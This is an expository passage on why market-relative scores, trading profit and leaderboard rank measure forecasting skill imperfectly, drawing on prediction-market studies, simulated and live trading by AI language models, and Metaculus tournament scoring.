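| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

A's rule would work quite well for politics. If we ignore any general lean, a political contract priced at 20% between a week and a month before closing has about a 7% chance of paying, so 10% is a much better forecast than 20%. But a weather contract priced at 20% in its last hour has about a 28% chance of paying, so the rule moves that forecast in the wrong direction and makes its calibration error about five times as large.

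The size of the bias also depends on the exchange. The average slope for politics is 1.64 on Kalshi and 1.31 on Polymarket, so a price of 20% corresponds to a probability of roughly 9% on Kalshi and 14% on Polymarket. On Kalshi, large political trades happened at more biased prices than single-contract trades, but the difference on Polymarket was small enough to be due to chance.

Even among studies of Kalshi, results for political markets differ. Bürgi and colleagues found a weaker favourite–longshot pattern in politics than in most other categories, and it wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The results may differ partly because they used at most one price per contract per day, from only the last ten days before closing, while *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* counts every trade between 5 and 95 cents, including those made months earlier.

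In sports, the right correction to market prices can change during a single game. Moshrefi found that hockey contracts trading at 10 to 40 cents in the last ten minutes almost never paid out, so lowering a 20% forecast to 10% would still leave it much too high. Prices earlier in the game were accurate, so the same cut would have made them worse. Older studies of baseball and hockey betting found the opposite bias, with favourites overpriced.

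The bias on Kalshi may also be fading. Bürgi and colleagues estimate that a Yes contract bought at 95 cents earned about 2.8 cents before fees in 2024 but only 0.1 cents in the first four months of 2025. The 2025 figure is imprecise, and cheap Yes contracts stayed about as overpriced as before. The researchers suggest that traders may not have known about the pattern, and that it could disappear now that it is public. Whelan, one of the researchers, predicts in *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future* that biases will decline over time.

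If A applied the same rule in B's market, where prices are already accurate, A would change 10% to 3% and 90% to 97%. A's Brier score would be 0.095, worse than the 0.09 that anyone could get by copying the prices.

### Bias, information and noise

One forecaster can beat another by being better informed or by making fewer mistakes with the same information, even when there is no market to correct. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a model to separate these causes in *Bias, Information, Noise* and applied it to the superforecasters.

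They illustrate it with someone who flips a fair coin twice while forecasters predict the chance of two heads. A forecaster with no information about the results should answer 25%.

- A forecaster with bias thinks that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and says 36%.
- A forecaster with information has seen the first toss. They say 0% after tails and 50% after heads.
- A forecaster with noise hears the results of two tosses and doesn't realise that one of them has nothing to do with the outcome. They say 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise.

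For real events, the model adds up every relevant signal into a total, Z*, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. Each forecaster has an impression of that total, Z, based on whatever signals they noticed, including some irrelevant ones. Then

bias = average of Z − average of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − information

The variance of Z* is 1, so a forecaster with information of 1 and no bias or noise would know every outcome. Forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, so they report the probability Φ(Z/√(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To explain why one group scored better than another, the researchers replaced the first group's bias, information and noise with the second group's, one at a time, and recorded how much the expected Brier score fell. The result depends on the order of the replacements, so they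 averaged over all six orders.

The analysis used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project made 30 days before each question was settled. The last three columns give the improvement from each source as a percentage of the first group's expected score.

| Comparison | Brier score | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.21 → 0.19 | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
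| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.19 → 0.14 | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14 → 0.08 | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |

Lower noise accounted for about half of the superforecasters' estimated advantage over trained teams. The researchers concluded that superforecasters owed more to discipline than to reading the news unusually well. But superforecasters also knew more, with an information level of 0.60 against 0.44 for the trained teams. The evidence that they were less biased was weaker, with a probability of only 73%. The fitted model's estimated improvements add up to about a third, although the actual Brier score fell by about 40%.

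The model counts only a general tendency to forecast too high or too low as bias, and treats overconfidence and underconfidence as noise. In A's market, the errors at 20% and 80% cancel, so the crowd would have no bias in this sense, and A's correction would appear as a reduction in noise. The model's division between noise and information is not the same as the division between what forecasters like A can fix and what forecasters like B know.

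Removing some noise also takes more than a correction. The third coin forecaster has a Brier score of 0.25. Two heads come up half the time after a forecast of 100%, and one time in six after a forecast of 0%. Somebody who noticed this could recalibrate the forecasts to 50% and 17%, which would lower the score to 0.167. This fixed rule achieves two-thirds of the possible improvement. To achieve the rest and reach 0.125, the forecaster would have to learn which toss matters. We can't tell from the finding that superforecasters had less noise how much of the reduction came from correction and how much from knowledge.

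The same model helps to explain why crowds that don't trade are also often too close to 50%. Someone who should say 98% can be too high by only two points but too low by far more, so averaging many noisy forecasts pulls the result towards the middle. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averages improved on individual forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduced bias and made better use of the forecasters' information.

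### Is correcting a crowd a forecasting skill?

The case against calling A a skilled forecaster runs as follows:

1. Forecasting skill is the ability to judge how likely events are from what one knows about them.
2. A's method needs a crowd. Without a price, A has nothing to correct.
3. A's method fails when the crowd's bias changes, even if the events are as predictable as before.
4. A's method provides nothing new about any particular event. Two events with the same price always get the same forecast.
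5. So A's better score is not evidence of forecasting skill.

The need for a crowd is a weak objection by itself. Weather services apply statistical corrections to the output of computer models, and the corrected forecasts are useful. But it would be odd to credit the correction with information about the atmosphere that comes from the model. Likewise, all the resolution in A's forecasts comes from the traders.

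The argument that biases change is stronger, because they vary so much between weather and politics, or between the middle and the end of a hockey game. B's knowledge can also go out of date, for example if B is an expert on a government that has just fallen. But A's forecasts, unlike B's, can get worse simply because different people have joined the market.

A forecaster who applies a single rule to every price, as A does, provides nothing new. The same is less clearly true of one who uses different rules for different subjects. Suppose 50 political contracts and 50 weather contracts are all priced at 20%, but their true chances are 7% and 28% respectively, as above. A forecaster who knows only how traders err on each subject can separate the two groups, which raises resolution by about 0.01, as much as B gained by studying the events. An evaluator who wants to exclude this kind of gain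 has to recalibrate the prices separately for each subject, much as they would score each town's rain forecasts against that town's own climate.

A's defenders can also say that the corrected probability is better, and that this matters to people who use forecasts. Suppose a business can insure against each of the 50 less likely events for $15, and loses $100 whenever an uninsured one happens. In A's market, a manager who trusts the market price of 20% insures against everything and spends $750. With A's forecast of 10%, the manager buys no insurance and loses $500, saving $250. In B's market, a manager who trusts the market price of 10% buys no insurance and loses $500. With B's forecasts, the manager insures only against the 25 riskier events and spends $375, saving $125. A and B improved the Brier score equally, but A's correction is worth twice as much to this business.

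Finding the correction can also take knowledge. A has to work out which records are relevant, whether the pattern is more than luck, and whether it will continue. "Contracts priced at 20% pay 10% of the time" is a base rate, and good forecasters routinely use base rates. The Good Judgment Project trained its volunteers to look for comparable past cases. Satopää and colleagues say that choosing the right comparison and collecting the data takes skill and effort. Someone who correctly predicts that traders will overreact to a political scandal also needs to understand something about politics.

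These replies show that A has a valuable skill, but they don't justify inferring A's knowledge of the events from A's score. Once somebody has published the correction, anyone can copy it from a table and get the same score. This matters to someone deciding whether to consult A about other questions, but not to someone who only needs better probabilities for contracts on that exchange.

### A question that no crowd has priced

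Questions such as whether a hospital will run short of a particular antibiotic next winter rarely have a useful prediction market. Asterisk reports that Kalshi's weekly markets on COVID cases and vaccinations averaged only $8,000 in trading, and that no hospital system or disease agency seems to have adopted them.

A's rule gives no answer because it has no price to correct, so the defence that corrected probabilities are better doesn't apply. What A learned while finding the bias might help a little. If the hospital's pharmacist says 20%, A might suspect that people exaggerate small risks and lower the estimate. But A would need some reason to think that the pharmacist errs like a trader in political contracts rather than like one in weather contracts.

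B's record in the market doesn't establish that B would do much better either. Suppose B knows only whether each event is more or less likely than its price implies. Without the prices, B can't tell the events that happen 20% of the time from those that always happen, because both belong to the "more likely" half. Together, they happen 60% of the time, and the events in the "less likely" half happen 40% of the time. B's best forecasts would then be 60% and 40%, for a Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. B might know much more than this, but the evaluator would have to hide the prices to find out.

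The Good Judgment Project provides some evidence on how well successful traders forecast without a market. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared top earners in a prediction market with people who had ranked at the top for stating accurate probabilities. In a later season, both groups stated probabilities and received Brier scores. The two groups were about equally accurate, although the researchers had expected the traders to do worse because some of their success might have come from skill at trading.

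That is good evidence that the top traders in this tournament weren't just exploiting a pattern in the prices. It is weaker evidence about a trader on Kalshi today, who can look up the average return on 5-cent contracts and automate selling them. Elite forecasters in the project also worked in teams and could see one another's forecasts, so they still had a crowd to learn from.

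## Why trading profit does not measure accuracy

A trader's profit depends on the size of each bet and the price paid for it, and neither affects a Brier score. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly how profit and accuracy are related, which explains why a forecaster who is less accurate than the market can make money and a more accurate one can lose it.

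### The profit identity

Suppose a contract costs q, and a forecaster who puts the chance at p buys 2(p − q) contracts. If p is below q, this number is negative, and the forecaster bets on No instead. Each Yes contract earns o − q, where o is again the outcome (1 or 0), so the profit is

2(p − q)(o − q) = [(q − o)² − (p − o)²] + (p − q)²

which anyone can check by multiplying out both sides. The part in square brackets is the market's squared error minus the forecaster's. It is the amount by which the forecaster beat the market's Brier score, or the score gap. The last term measures how far the forecaster disagreed with the market, and it is never negative. If buying the contracts pushes their price up, the extra cost comes off the total:

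profit = score gap + (p − q)² − cost of moving the price

This holds for each bet, so it also holds for the average of any number of bets. Gu and colleagues prove a version for every proper scoring rule, and each rule has its own formula for the size of the bet.

In one of their examples, the forecast is 90%, the price is 50 cents and the true chance is 60%. The forecaster buys 0.8 contracts, each worth an average of 10 cents more than it costs, for an expected profit of 8 cents. The trade is profitable on average even though the forecast is 30 points from the true chance and the price is only 10 points from it. The expected score gap is 0.1² − 0.3² = −0.08, and adding the disagreement term, 0.4² = 0.16, gives the expected profit of $0.08.

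A forecast makes a profit before costs if it is on the same side of the price as the true chance, but it beats the market's score only if it is closer to the true chance than the price is. In this example, any forecast above 50% is profitable, but only those between 50% and 70% beat the market's score.

A forecaster can even make more money by exaggerating. Someone who correctly said 60% would buy 0.2 contracts and make 2 cents on average, a quarter of what the 90% forecaster makes. Both earn an average of 20% on the money they stake, but the 90% forecaster stakes four times as much. Ranking them by profit would therefore favor the less accurate forecaster.

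### How accurate forecasters lose money

On a single yes/no event, a forecaster who expects to beat the market's score also expects a profit before costs, because the forecast must be on the right side of the price. Over several events, the same forecaster can lose money by betting the wrong amounts.

For example, suppose ten contracts cost 50 cents each. Nine of the events have a 45% chance, and the forecaster says 51% for each. The tenth has a 90% chance, and the forecaster says 90%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is better than the market's by 0.015 per event. But betting $1 on the forecaster's favoured side of every contract loses an expected 10 cents on each of the nine and gains 80 cents on the tenth, for a total expected loss of 10 cents. The 2(p − q) rule has an expected profit of 31 cents because it puts almost nothing on the nine small disagreements.

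Gu and colleagues give another example using Kelly betting, the best-known rule for choosing the size of a bet. A Kelly bettor stakes whatever fraction of their wealth would make it grow fastest in the long run if their forecast were correct. For a yes/no contract with p above q, that fraction is (p − q)/(1 − q), so someone who says 90% when the price is 50 cents stakes 80% of everything they own. If an event has several possible outcomes, the bettor divides the money among them in proportion to the forecast:

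| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Price | 80 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Contracts bought with $1 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

The forecast is poor but slightly better than the price, with squared distances from the true chances that add up to 0.92, compared with 0.98 for the price. The Kelly bettor nevertheless gets back, on average, only $0.08 + $0.32 + $0.32 = $0.72 of each dollar. Buying and selling 2(p − q) contracts on each outcome would make an expected profit of 14 cents.

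Kelly betting fails here because it depends on the ratio of the forecast to the price. The forecaster was right to lower outcome 1 from 80% to 64%, a cut of one fifth, and wrong to lower outcome 3 from 10% to 4%, a cut of three fifths, so the mistake affects the bets more than the improvement does. Each dollar becomes the forecast for the outcome that occurs divided by its price, so the logarithm of a Kelly bettor's wealth changes by exactly the gap between the forecaster's logarithmic score and the market's. This forecaster has a better Brier score than the market but a much worse logarithmic score.

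Gu and colleagues also prove that, in a market where trades don't move the price, every score has essentially one betting rule that guarantees an expected profit to anyone who beats the market on that score. Any other rule, apart from trivial changes such as doubling every bet, will sometimes lose money for a forecaster who is more accurate than the market.

### Automated market makers and order books

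An automated market maker of the kind Hanson proposed makes profit match score by raising the price as a trader buys. In the version based on the Brier score, the price rises evenly from 50 to 90 cents while the 90% forecaster buys 0.8 contracts. The average price is 70 cents, so the contracts cost 56 cents. Their expected value is 48 cents, so the forecaster's expected loss is 8 cents, which equals the score gap.

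The extra cost of buying cancels the disagreement term for any forecast. The average price is halfway between q and p, so the buyer pays (p − q)/2 more than q for each of 2(p − q) contracts, or (p − q)² extra in total.

On an order book, the extra cost depends on what other traders have offered. If somebody is offering thousands of contracts at 50 cents, the 90% forecaster can buy all 0.8 contracts at that price and has an expected profit of 8 cents. If there are only a few offers, the forecaster pays more and might lose money. A forecaster who says 51% when traders can sell at 49 cents and buy at 53 may be right, but has no profitable trade to make.

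Gu and colleagues explain why the largest exchanges use order books anyway. A sponsor has to fund each automated market in advance and can't adjust the market's formula when news arrives, and US derivatives rules are written for order books. Polymarket started with an automated market maker and later switched to an order book.

### What 18 AI models would have earned

Gu and colleagues simulated bets based on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models on settled Kalshi and Polymarket events. They made each bet proportional to p − q, used the price available when the model made its forecast, and assumed that the bets didn't move prices. Some of the 18 are the same model with a different prompt, which they mark with a letter. The table shows six of the 18, with 95% intervals for the score gap and returns as a percentage of the money staked.

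| Model | Average score gap over the market | Return from score gap | Return from disagreement | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +0.0076 (0.0014 to 0.0136) | +11.7% | +27.2% | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 (0.0008 to 0.0073) | +12.3% | +16.7% | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.0033 (0.0003 to 0.0067) | +10.9% | +15.9% | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −0.0059 (−0.0129 to 0.0009) | −15.4% | +32.2% | +16.8% |
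| GPT-5.4 | −0.0203 (−0.0258 to −0.0159) | −65.0% | +64.8% | −0.2% |
| Qwen 3.5+ (B) | −0.0342 (−0.0415 to −0.0272) | −58.4% | +64.0% | +5.6% |

Ten of the 18 models made a simulated profit, but only five were more accurate than the market. Qwen 3.5+ (B) had the worst score gap and still made a small profit, although its return could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.5 (B)'s profit is harder to attribute to chance, because its 95% interval runs from 2% to 33%.

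Even for the five accurate models, disagreement contributed more to profit than the score gap did. The two terms would be equal if a forecaster's disagreements with the market were the right size on average. A larger disagreement term means the forecasts moved too far from the price. For GPT-5.5 (B), the figures imply that the best forecasts on these events would have moved only about a quarter of the way from the price to the model's number. The 90% forecaster also moved too far, since the true chance of 60% is a quarter of the way from 50% to 90%.

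A profit under this betting rule is therefore some evidence that the forecasts tend to be below the price when it is too high and above it when it is too low. But a model could achieve that just by giving overpriced longshots a probability below their price, as forecaster A does.

The same forecasts produced very different returns under different betting rules. Claude Fable 5 made 29% when bets were proportional to its disagreements with the market and about 2% with equal bets on every market, but it lost 19% with a single bet per event on the largest disagreement. Kelly betting lost everything on Claude Fable 5's forecasts and multiplied the money more than thirteenfold on GPT-5.6 Sol's, even though the two models' score gaps were nearly the same. Both Kelly results have enormous margins of error because they depend on a few very large bets.

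Gu and colleagues also simulated four forecasters on 27,516 real markets and gave them all the same Brier score, somewhat worse than the market's. With bets proportional to their disagreement with the market price, the forecasters lost between 30% and 77% of the money they staked. The one that stayed closest to the price lost the most, because a forecaster that never disagrees with the price by much has to be on the wrong side very often to get such a bad score.

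### A live trial with $200

In April and May 2026, Gu and colleagues had a program running Gemini 3 trade on Kalshi for 26 days, starting with $200. One of the five researchers works for Kalshi. The program looked for trades every two hours, made 1,605 forecasts and traded in 129 markets. It paid $26.31 in fees and finished with $360.67, a gain of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the gain would have been 24%.

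The researchers calculate that the score gap accounts for about 72 of the 80 percentage points. That would be impressive if it lasted, but one month of trading with a few large winners is too little evidence to tell whether it would. The betting rule did survive real fees, price gaps and unfilled orders, which is what the researchers say the trial was meant to test.

The program also bought and sold as prices changed, instead of holding every contract until it settled. For this kind of trading, the next market price replaces the outcome in the profit identity. A trader can therefore make money by predicting how other traders will react to news, even if everyone is wrong about the event.

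### Returns and Brier scores on Prophet Arena

Some of the same researchers had earlier compared profit with accuracy on Prophet Arena, a benchmark introduced in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025). They gave 23 AI models the same news articles and market prices, and asked for forecasts on 1,367 Kalshi events, about three quarters of them in sports. To calculate returns, they bet $1 in every market on whichever side looked like better value given the model's forecast.

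| | Brier score | Rank by Brier score | Money back per $1 | Rank by return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 0.184 | 1 | $0.94 | 6 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 3 | $0.90 | 10 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning effort) | 0.188 | 4 | $0.87 | 19 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 6 | $0.86 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 10 | $0.98 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 16 | $0.97 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 24 | $0.88 | 14 |

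Every model lost money, including those that were about as accurate as the market. DeepSeek-R1 had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 50% would have had, but it lost less money than Grok-4. Across the 23 models and the market price, the rank correlation between accuracy and return is only about 0.17, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

Much of this disorder is noise. The margin of error for GPT-4o's return is 10 cents either way, a range that includes most of the other models' returns. The Brier scores are more precise because no single squared error can exceed 1, while $1 spent on a 2-cent contract can pay $50.

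The rest comes from how the test places its bets. It bets $1 whether the forecast differs from the price by one point or forty, so it has the same weakness as the ten-contract example above. It also ignores how far a forecast is from the truth as long as the side is right. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the price is again 50 cents and the true chance is 60%. A forecaster who says 45% has a better expected Brier score than one who says 90%, but loses an average of 10 cents per contract while the other makes 10 cents.

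### Who would have beaten Kalshi in the 2024 elections

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, used profit to compare Kalshi with other forecasts of the 2024 US elections, using trading data supplied by Kalshi. For each forecaster, they imagined a trader who bought one Kalshi contract a day during the last month before the vote, on whichever side was too cheap according to that forecaster's probabilities. The table shows the trader's profit or loss per dollar, before fees. The last three forecasters are statistical models based mainly on polls.

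| Forecaster the trader believes | Presidency | Seven battleground states | Senate races | House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | +$0.73 | +$0.49 | +$0.05 | $0.00 (16 of 24 districts) |
| Betfair, a British betting exchange | +$0.51 | −$0.36 | | |
| Silver Bulletin | −$0.92 | | | |
| FiveThirtyEight | −$0.92 | −$0.83 | +$0.05 | +$0.58 |
| The Economist | −$1.00 | −$0.50 | −$0.07 | |

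The markets' apparently decisive win over the models in the presidency column depends on a single outcome, because all thirty days of trading were on the same election. Polymarket gave Trump an average chance of 59.5%, Kalshi was 2.4 points lower, and the models' forecasts were 50% or 51%. Trump won, so a trader whose forecast was above Kalshi's made money, and one whose forecast was below it lost money. If Harris had won, the gains and losses would have been roughly reversed.

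The Senate column shows a profit without better accuracy. FiveThirtyEight's Brier score for these races was 0.094, slightly worse than Kalshi's 0.090, but a trader using its forecasts would have made 5 cents per dollar. In the House races, FiveThirtyEight was clearly more accurate, scoring 0.192 against Kalshi's 0.241. However, Kalshi had opened those 24 contracts six days before the election, and people traded only $236,000 in them, so the model was being compared with a very small crowd.

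An exchange's rules can also create apparent profits. Crane and Strumpf describe an earlier analysis of the 2020 election by Crane and Vinson, which used prices from PredictIt, an exchange that charged high fees and let each trader put at most $850 into a contract. A trader following FiveThirtyEight would have made money there only on contracts that were nearly certain to pay. If such a contract cost 94 cents and FiveThirtyEight gave it a 99% chance of paying, traders on an exchange without limits would buy it until the price approached 99 cents. On PredictIt, the limit stopped them from buying enough, and the fees removed much of their incentive to buy. The 5-cent difference could therefore persist because of PredictIt's rules, so it is very weak evidence of FiveThirtyEight's skill.

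### Profit without foresight

Some traders make money without having a better forecast than anyone else. Market makers offer to both buy and sell, and earn the difference between the prices. A trader who sold one Yes and one No on the Kalshi inflation contract mentioned earlier collected $1.04 and would owe $1 whatever happened to inflation.

Market makers also benefit from the mistakes of other traders. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) examined 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that people bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly end in No. The market makers who sold to these bettors earned enough to cover their losses to better-informed traders. Although informed trading moved prices more in markets on a single name, market makers earned twice as much per contract there. They had the same advantage as forecaster A and could get it just by accepting the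 trades that came to them.

Crane and Strumpf's data on individual traders are consistent with this. People who made a single trade on Kalshi's 2024 election markets lost 56% of their money, while the 0.2% of users who made more than 5,000 trades earned 1.5% on the amount they traded. In the two main presidential contracts, this most active group's purchases won 50.8% of the time, slightly less than the 51.8% implied by the prices they paid. This comparison ignores the size of each purchase, but it shows no sign that the group was unusually good at picking the winner. Among all users with more than 100 trades, those who bet mainly on one side won far more often than their prices implied. But they had mostly backed Trump, and as Crane and Strumpf point out, one election isn't enough to tell skill from luck.

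Speed also helps traders profit. Joshua Della Vedova's 2026 study of 222 million Polymarket trades found that ordinary traders picked the winning side more often than automated accounts but lost money because they bought later and at worse prices, according to MyToken's *The House Always Wins*. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises the study as showing that forecasting skill and trading skill are almost unrelated. That conclusion is too strong if "accuracy" means how often a trader picks the winner. Anybody can win 93% of their bets by buying contracts at 95 cents, but they will lose money because their forecasts are slightly worse than the price. The study does show how much timing matters, however. Two people with the same forecast can get very different returns if one buys ten minutes before the other.

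Other traders profit from reading the rules carefully. In one of two winning trades that Gu and colleagues describe from their live trading, the contract was on whether the US president would sign any executive orders between April 19 and 25. He had signed a widely reported one on April 18, and Yes still cost 66 cents several days later. The program lowered its forecast to 31% because that order came before the window, and it made $19.23.

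The other contract asked whether the US oil reserve would be above 415 million barrels on April 1. The government had announced a large release of oil, so Yes cost only 12 cents. But the official count takes place at 7 a.m. on Fridays, and the first delivery contracts had gone out on the Friday of the last count. The program bought 81 Yes contracts and sold them the next day at 87 cents, when the report still showed 415.44 million barrels. These forecasts would also have had excellent Brier scores, so reading the rules closely can inflate a score as well as a profit. The program's success gave no information about how much oil the government was about to sell.

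Some profits come from information that nobody else could legally use. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* mentions a US servicemember who made over $400,000 on Polymarket by using classified plans to capture Venezuela's president, and a Google engineer who made over $1 million by using confidential search data. French authorities are investigating whether somebody used a hair dryer on an airport temperature sensor to win weather bets. Inside information makes a forecast more accurate, but it gives no reason to trust that person's other forecasts.

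Finally, when enough people trade, some will get rich by luck. A Wall Street Journal analysis of 1.6 million Polymarket accounts found that 0.1% of them, or about 1,600 accounts, took 67% of all profits and more than 70% lost money, according to Fintech Brainfood. If 1.6 million people each started with $100 and bet everything they had on ten fair coin flips in a row, about 1,560 would win every flip and end up with $102,400. The concentration of profits therefore doesn't prove that the top Polymarket accounts belong to skilled traders, though many of them probably do.

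### What AI forecasting companies say they have earned

Companies that sell AI forecasts often cite their trading profits. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post, reports two such claims, both of which the blogger believes. Preseen's founder said the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls, and that it had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

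Luck alone is an unlikely explanation for Preseen's result. If all prices are fair, no betting method gives a trader more than a 1-in-M chance of multiplying their money by M. Going from $35 to $2 million multiplies it by about 57,000. Among 1.6 million traders with no skill, as many as 28 might manage this, but there are far fewer AI forecasting companies than traders. A 25% gain is much less impressive, because a trader with no advantage can have up to an 80% chance of achieving one by risking a large loss.

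If Preseen had a real advantage, the profit doesn't show what it was. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI traders benefit from being fast and diligent. A person might spend hours finding and analysing one mispriced market, then manage to stake only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this in hundreds of markets every week, so it could earn far more than a human expert whose forecasts are equally good. When the blogger asked whether Preseen could multiply its money by the same amount again, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken the limited easy money on Kalshi.

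An AI that made "easy money" could have understood events better than the crowd, or it could have exploited overpriced longshots, stale prices and rules that other traders misread. To find out which, an evaluator would need every forecast the AI made, including those that didn't lead to a trade, and the market price at the time of each. The evaluator could then calculate the difference between the AI's accuracy score and the market's without using the profit figure.

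### The case for profit as a test

Profit still has advantages over an ordinary benchmark. Submitting a forecast to a leaderboard usually costs nothing, so a company can enter many systems and advertise the best one, whereas a trader loses money on failed attempts. Real trades also happen before the event, so nobody can use information that came out after a bet to improve the trading record.

Traders also can't choose an easy reference forecast. They earn nothing for telling longshots from near-certainties, for example, if prices already reflect that difference. However, they can choose markets where the other traders are easier to beat. Making a profit on House districts, where people traded $236,000, doesn't establish that a model could do the same in the presidential market, where people traded hundreds of times as much.

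Another argument is that competitors learn. Once their trading has removed a bias from market prices, a forecaster who relies on one fixed correction will stop making money, while one who keeps learning about the events may keep making it. Several years of profit in heavily traded markets are therefore much better evidence of knowledge than seven months of profit on a new exchange full of inexperienced bettors.

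Astral Codex Ten extends this argument to a future in which AIs do most of the trading. Companies might tune their AIs to do well on benchmarks, but people could instead trust whichever AI wins money from the others by trading. This would work well if all the AIs had the same speed, capital and fees. Otherwise, an AI might win because it has a faster connection to the exchange, even if its forecasts are the same as its rivals'.

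Strong competition also makes a lack of profit hard to interpret. If several AIs are equally well informed, their trades will move the price to what they all believe, leaving little profit for any of them. Even an excellent forecaster has no reason to trade when the price already matches its forecast.

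## Why rank among competitors does not measure accuracy

A forecaster's rank depends on who else enters the contest, just as a trader's profit depends on who takes the other side of the trade. An entrant can move up a leaderboard by forecasting more accurately, but also by facing weaker rivals, answering more questions or taking bigger risks.

### The peer score

Metaculus is an online platform where people forecast by stating probabilities instead of trading. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the peer score as the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everybody else's, multiplied by 100:

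peer score = 100 × (own logarithmic score − average logarithmic score of the other forecasters)

The peer scores on a question always add up to zero, because whatever one forecaster gains in a comparison, the other loses.

Suppose an event has an 80% chance and a forecaster says 80%. If all the rivals say 70%, the forecaster's expected peer score is

100 × [0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3)] = 2.6

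The same calculation gives 19.3 if the rivals all say 50%, and zero if they also say 80%. The forecast is equally accurate in all three cases.

Comparing forecasters on the same question adjusts for difficulty, since a surprising outcome hurts nearly everybody's score. The peer score is also proper, because forecasters can't change their rivals' scores and so do best on average by reporting what they believe. But peer scores from different groups of competitors aren't comparable. In a spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters averaged about 22.6 points when Metaculus scored them together with many AI forecasters, but they would have averaged zero if scored only against each other.

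A forecaster's rank can fall while its accuracy improves. Metaculus enters its own bots in these tournaments, all using the same simple prompt but different language models. The best of them came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 the following spring, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The spring bot used a newer model than the bot that came 2nd, so other people's bots had probably improved faster.

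People can also earn good peer scores by copying. The Metaculus community prediction is the median of all forecasts on a question, weighted toward recent ones. It averages 14.8 points and has ranked in the top ten on the site's main leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. Somebody who copied it on every question would therefore outrank almost all the forecasters who contributed to it. To prevent this, Metaculus hides the community prediction for the first part of many tournament questions.

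Ranking people may also affect what they share and whether they take part. *Challenges in Evaluating Forecaster Performance* argues that competitors have a reason to keep good evidence to themselves, and that those near the bottom may stop forecasting rather than keep showing poor results. If the weakest forecasters leave, everyone else's peer scores fall, even though their forecasts are no worse.

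### Why a prize for first place encourages exaggeration

Proper scores reward honesty only on average, so someone who only cares about coming first may do better by exaggerating.

Suppose ten people enter a contest with one question, and they all believe the chance is 60%. The best Brier score wins the prize, and the organiser draws lots if there is a tie. If everyone says 60%, each has a 10% chance of winning. Now suppose the tenth entrant says 70%:

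| | Brier score if the event happens (60%) | Brier score if it doesn't (40%) | Expected Brier score | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine who say 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 4.4% |
| The tenth, who says 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 60% |

The tenth entrant has the worst expected score and by far the best chance of winning.

If one of the other nine responds by saying 80%, that entrant wins whenever the event happens, and the one who said 70% has no chance. Someone else can then say 90%, or say 50% and win if the event doesn't happen. Entrants can keep gaining by changing their forecasts until six say 100% and four say 0%. Each then has a 10% chance of winning again, but the expected Brier score is 0.4 for those who say 100% and 0.6 for those who say 0%.

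Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) found that forecasters who want to beat a rival, and not just score well, should usually exaggerate their forecasts towards 0% or 100%. Such forecasters look overconfident even if their private beliefs are well calibrated.

The incentive to exaggerate weakens as the number of independent questions grows. If the contest has 100 questions like the one above, a tenth entrant who says 70% every time wins only if more than 65 of the events happen. The probability of that is about 13%. Saying 61% every time would still win about 46% of the time, because the nine honest entrants have identical scores and must split their chance of winning. But that exaggeration raises the expected Brier score by only 0.0001. Metaculus describes its tournament scoring as "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions.

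Metaculus divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total peer score, and pays nothing for a negative total. Doubling a total quadruples the prize, which encourages people to answer every question and to do so early. Squaring also rewards risk. A forecaster who is sure to finish with 1,000 points has a squared total of 1 million, while one with equal chances of 500 and 1,500 points averages 1.25 million. If many others share the pool, the gamble is worth about 25% more money for the same average score.

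Witkowski and colleagues designed a contest with a single winner that keeps honesty optimal. The organiser holds a lottery for one point on each question, and the entrant with the most points at the end wins. With n entrants, and S equal to 1 minus the squared error, each entrant's chance of getting the point is

(1/n) × (1 + own S − average S of the others)

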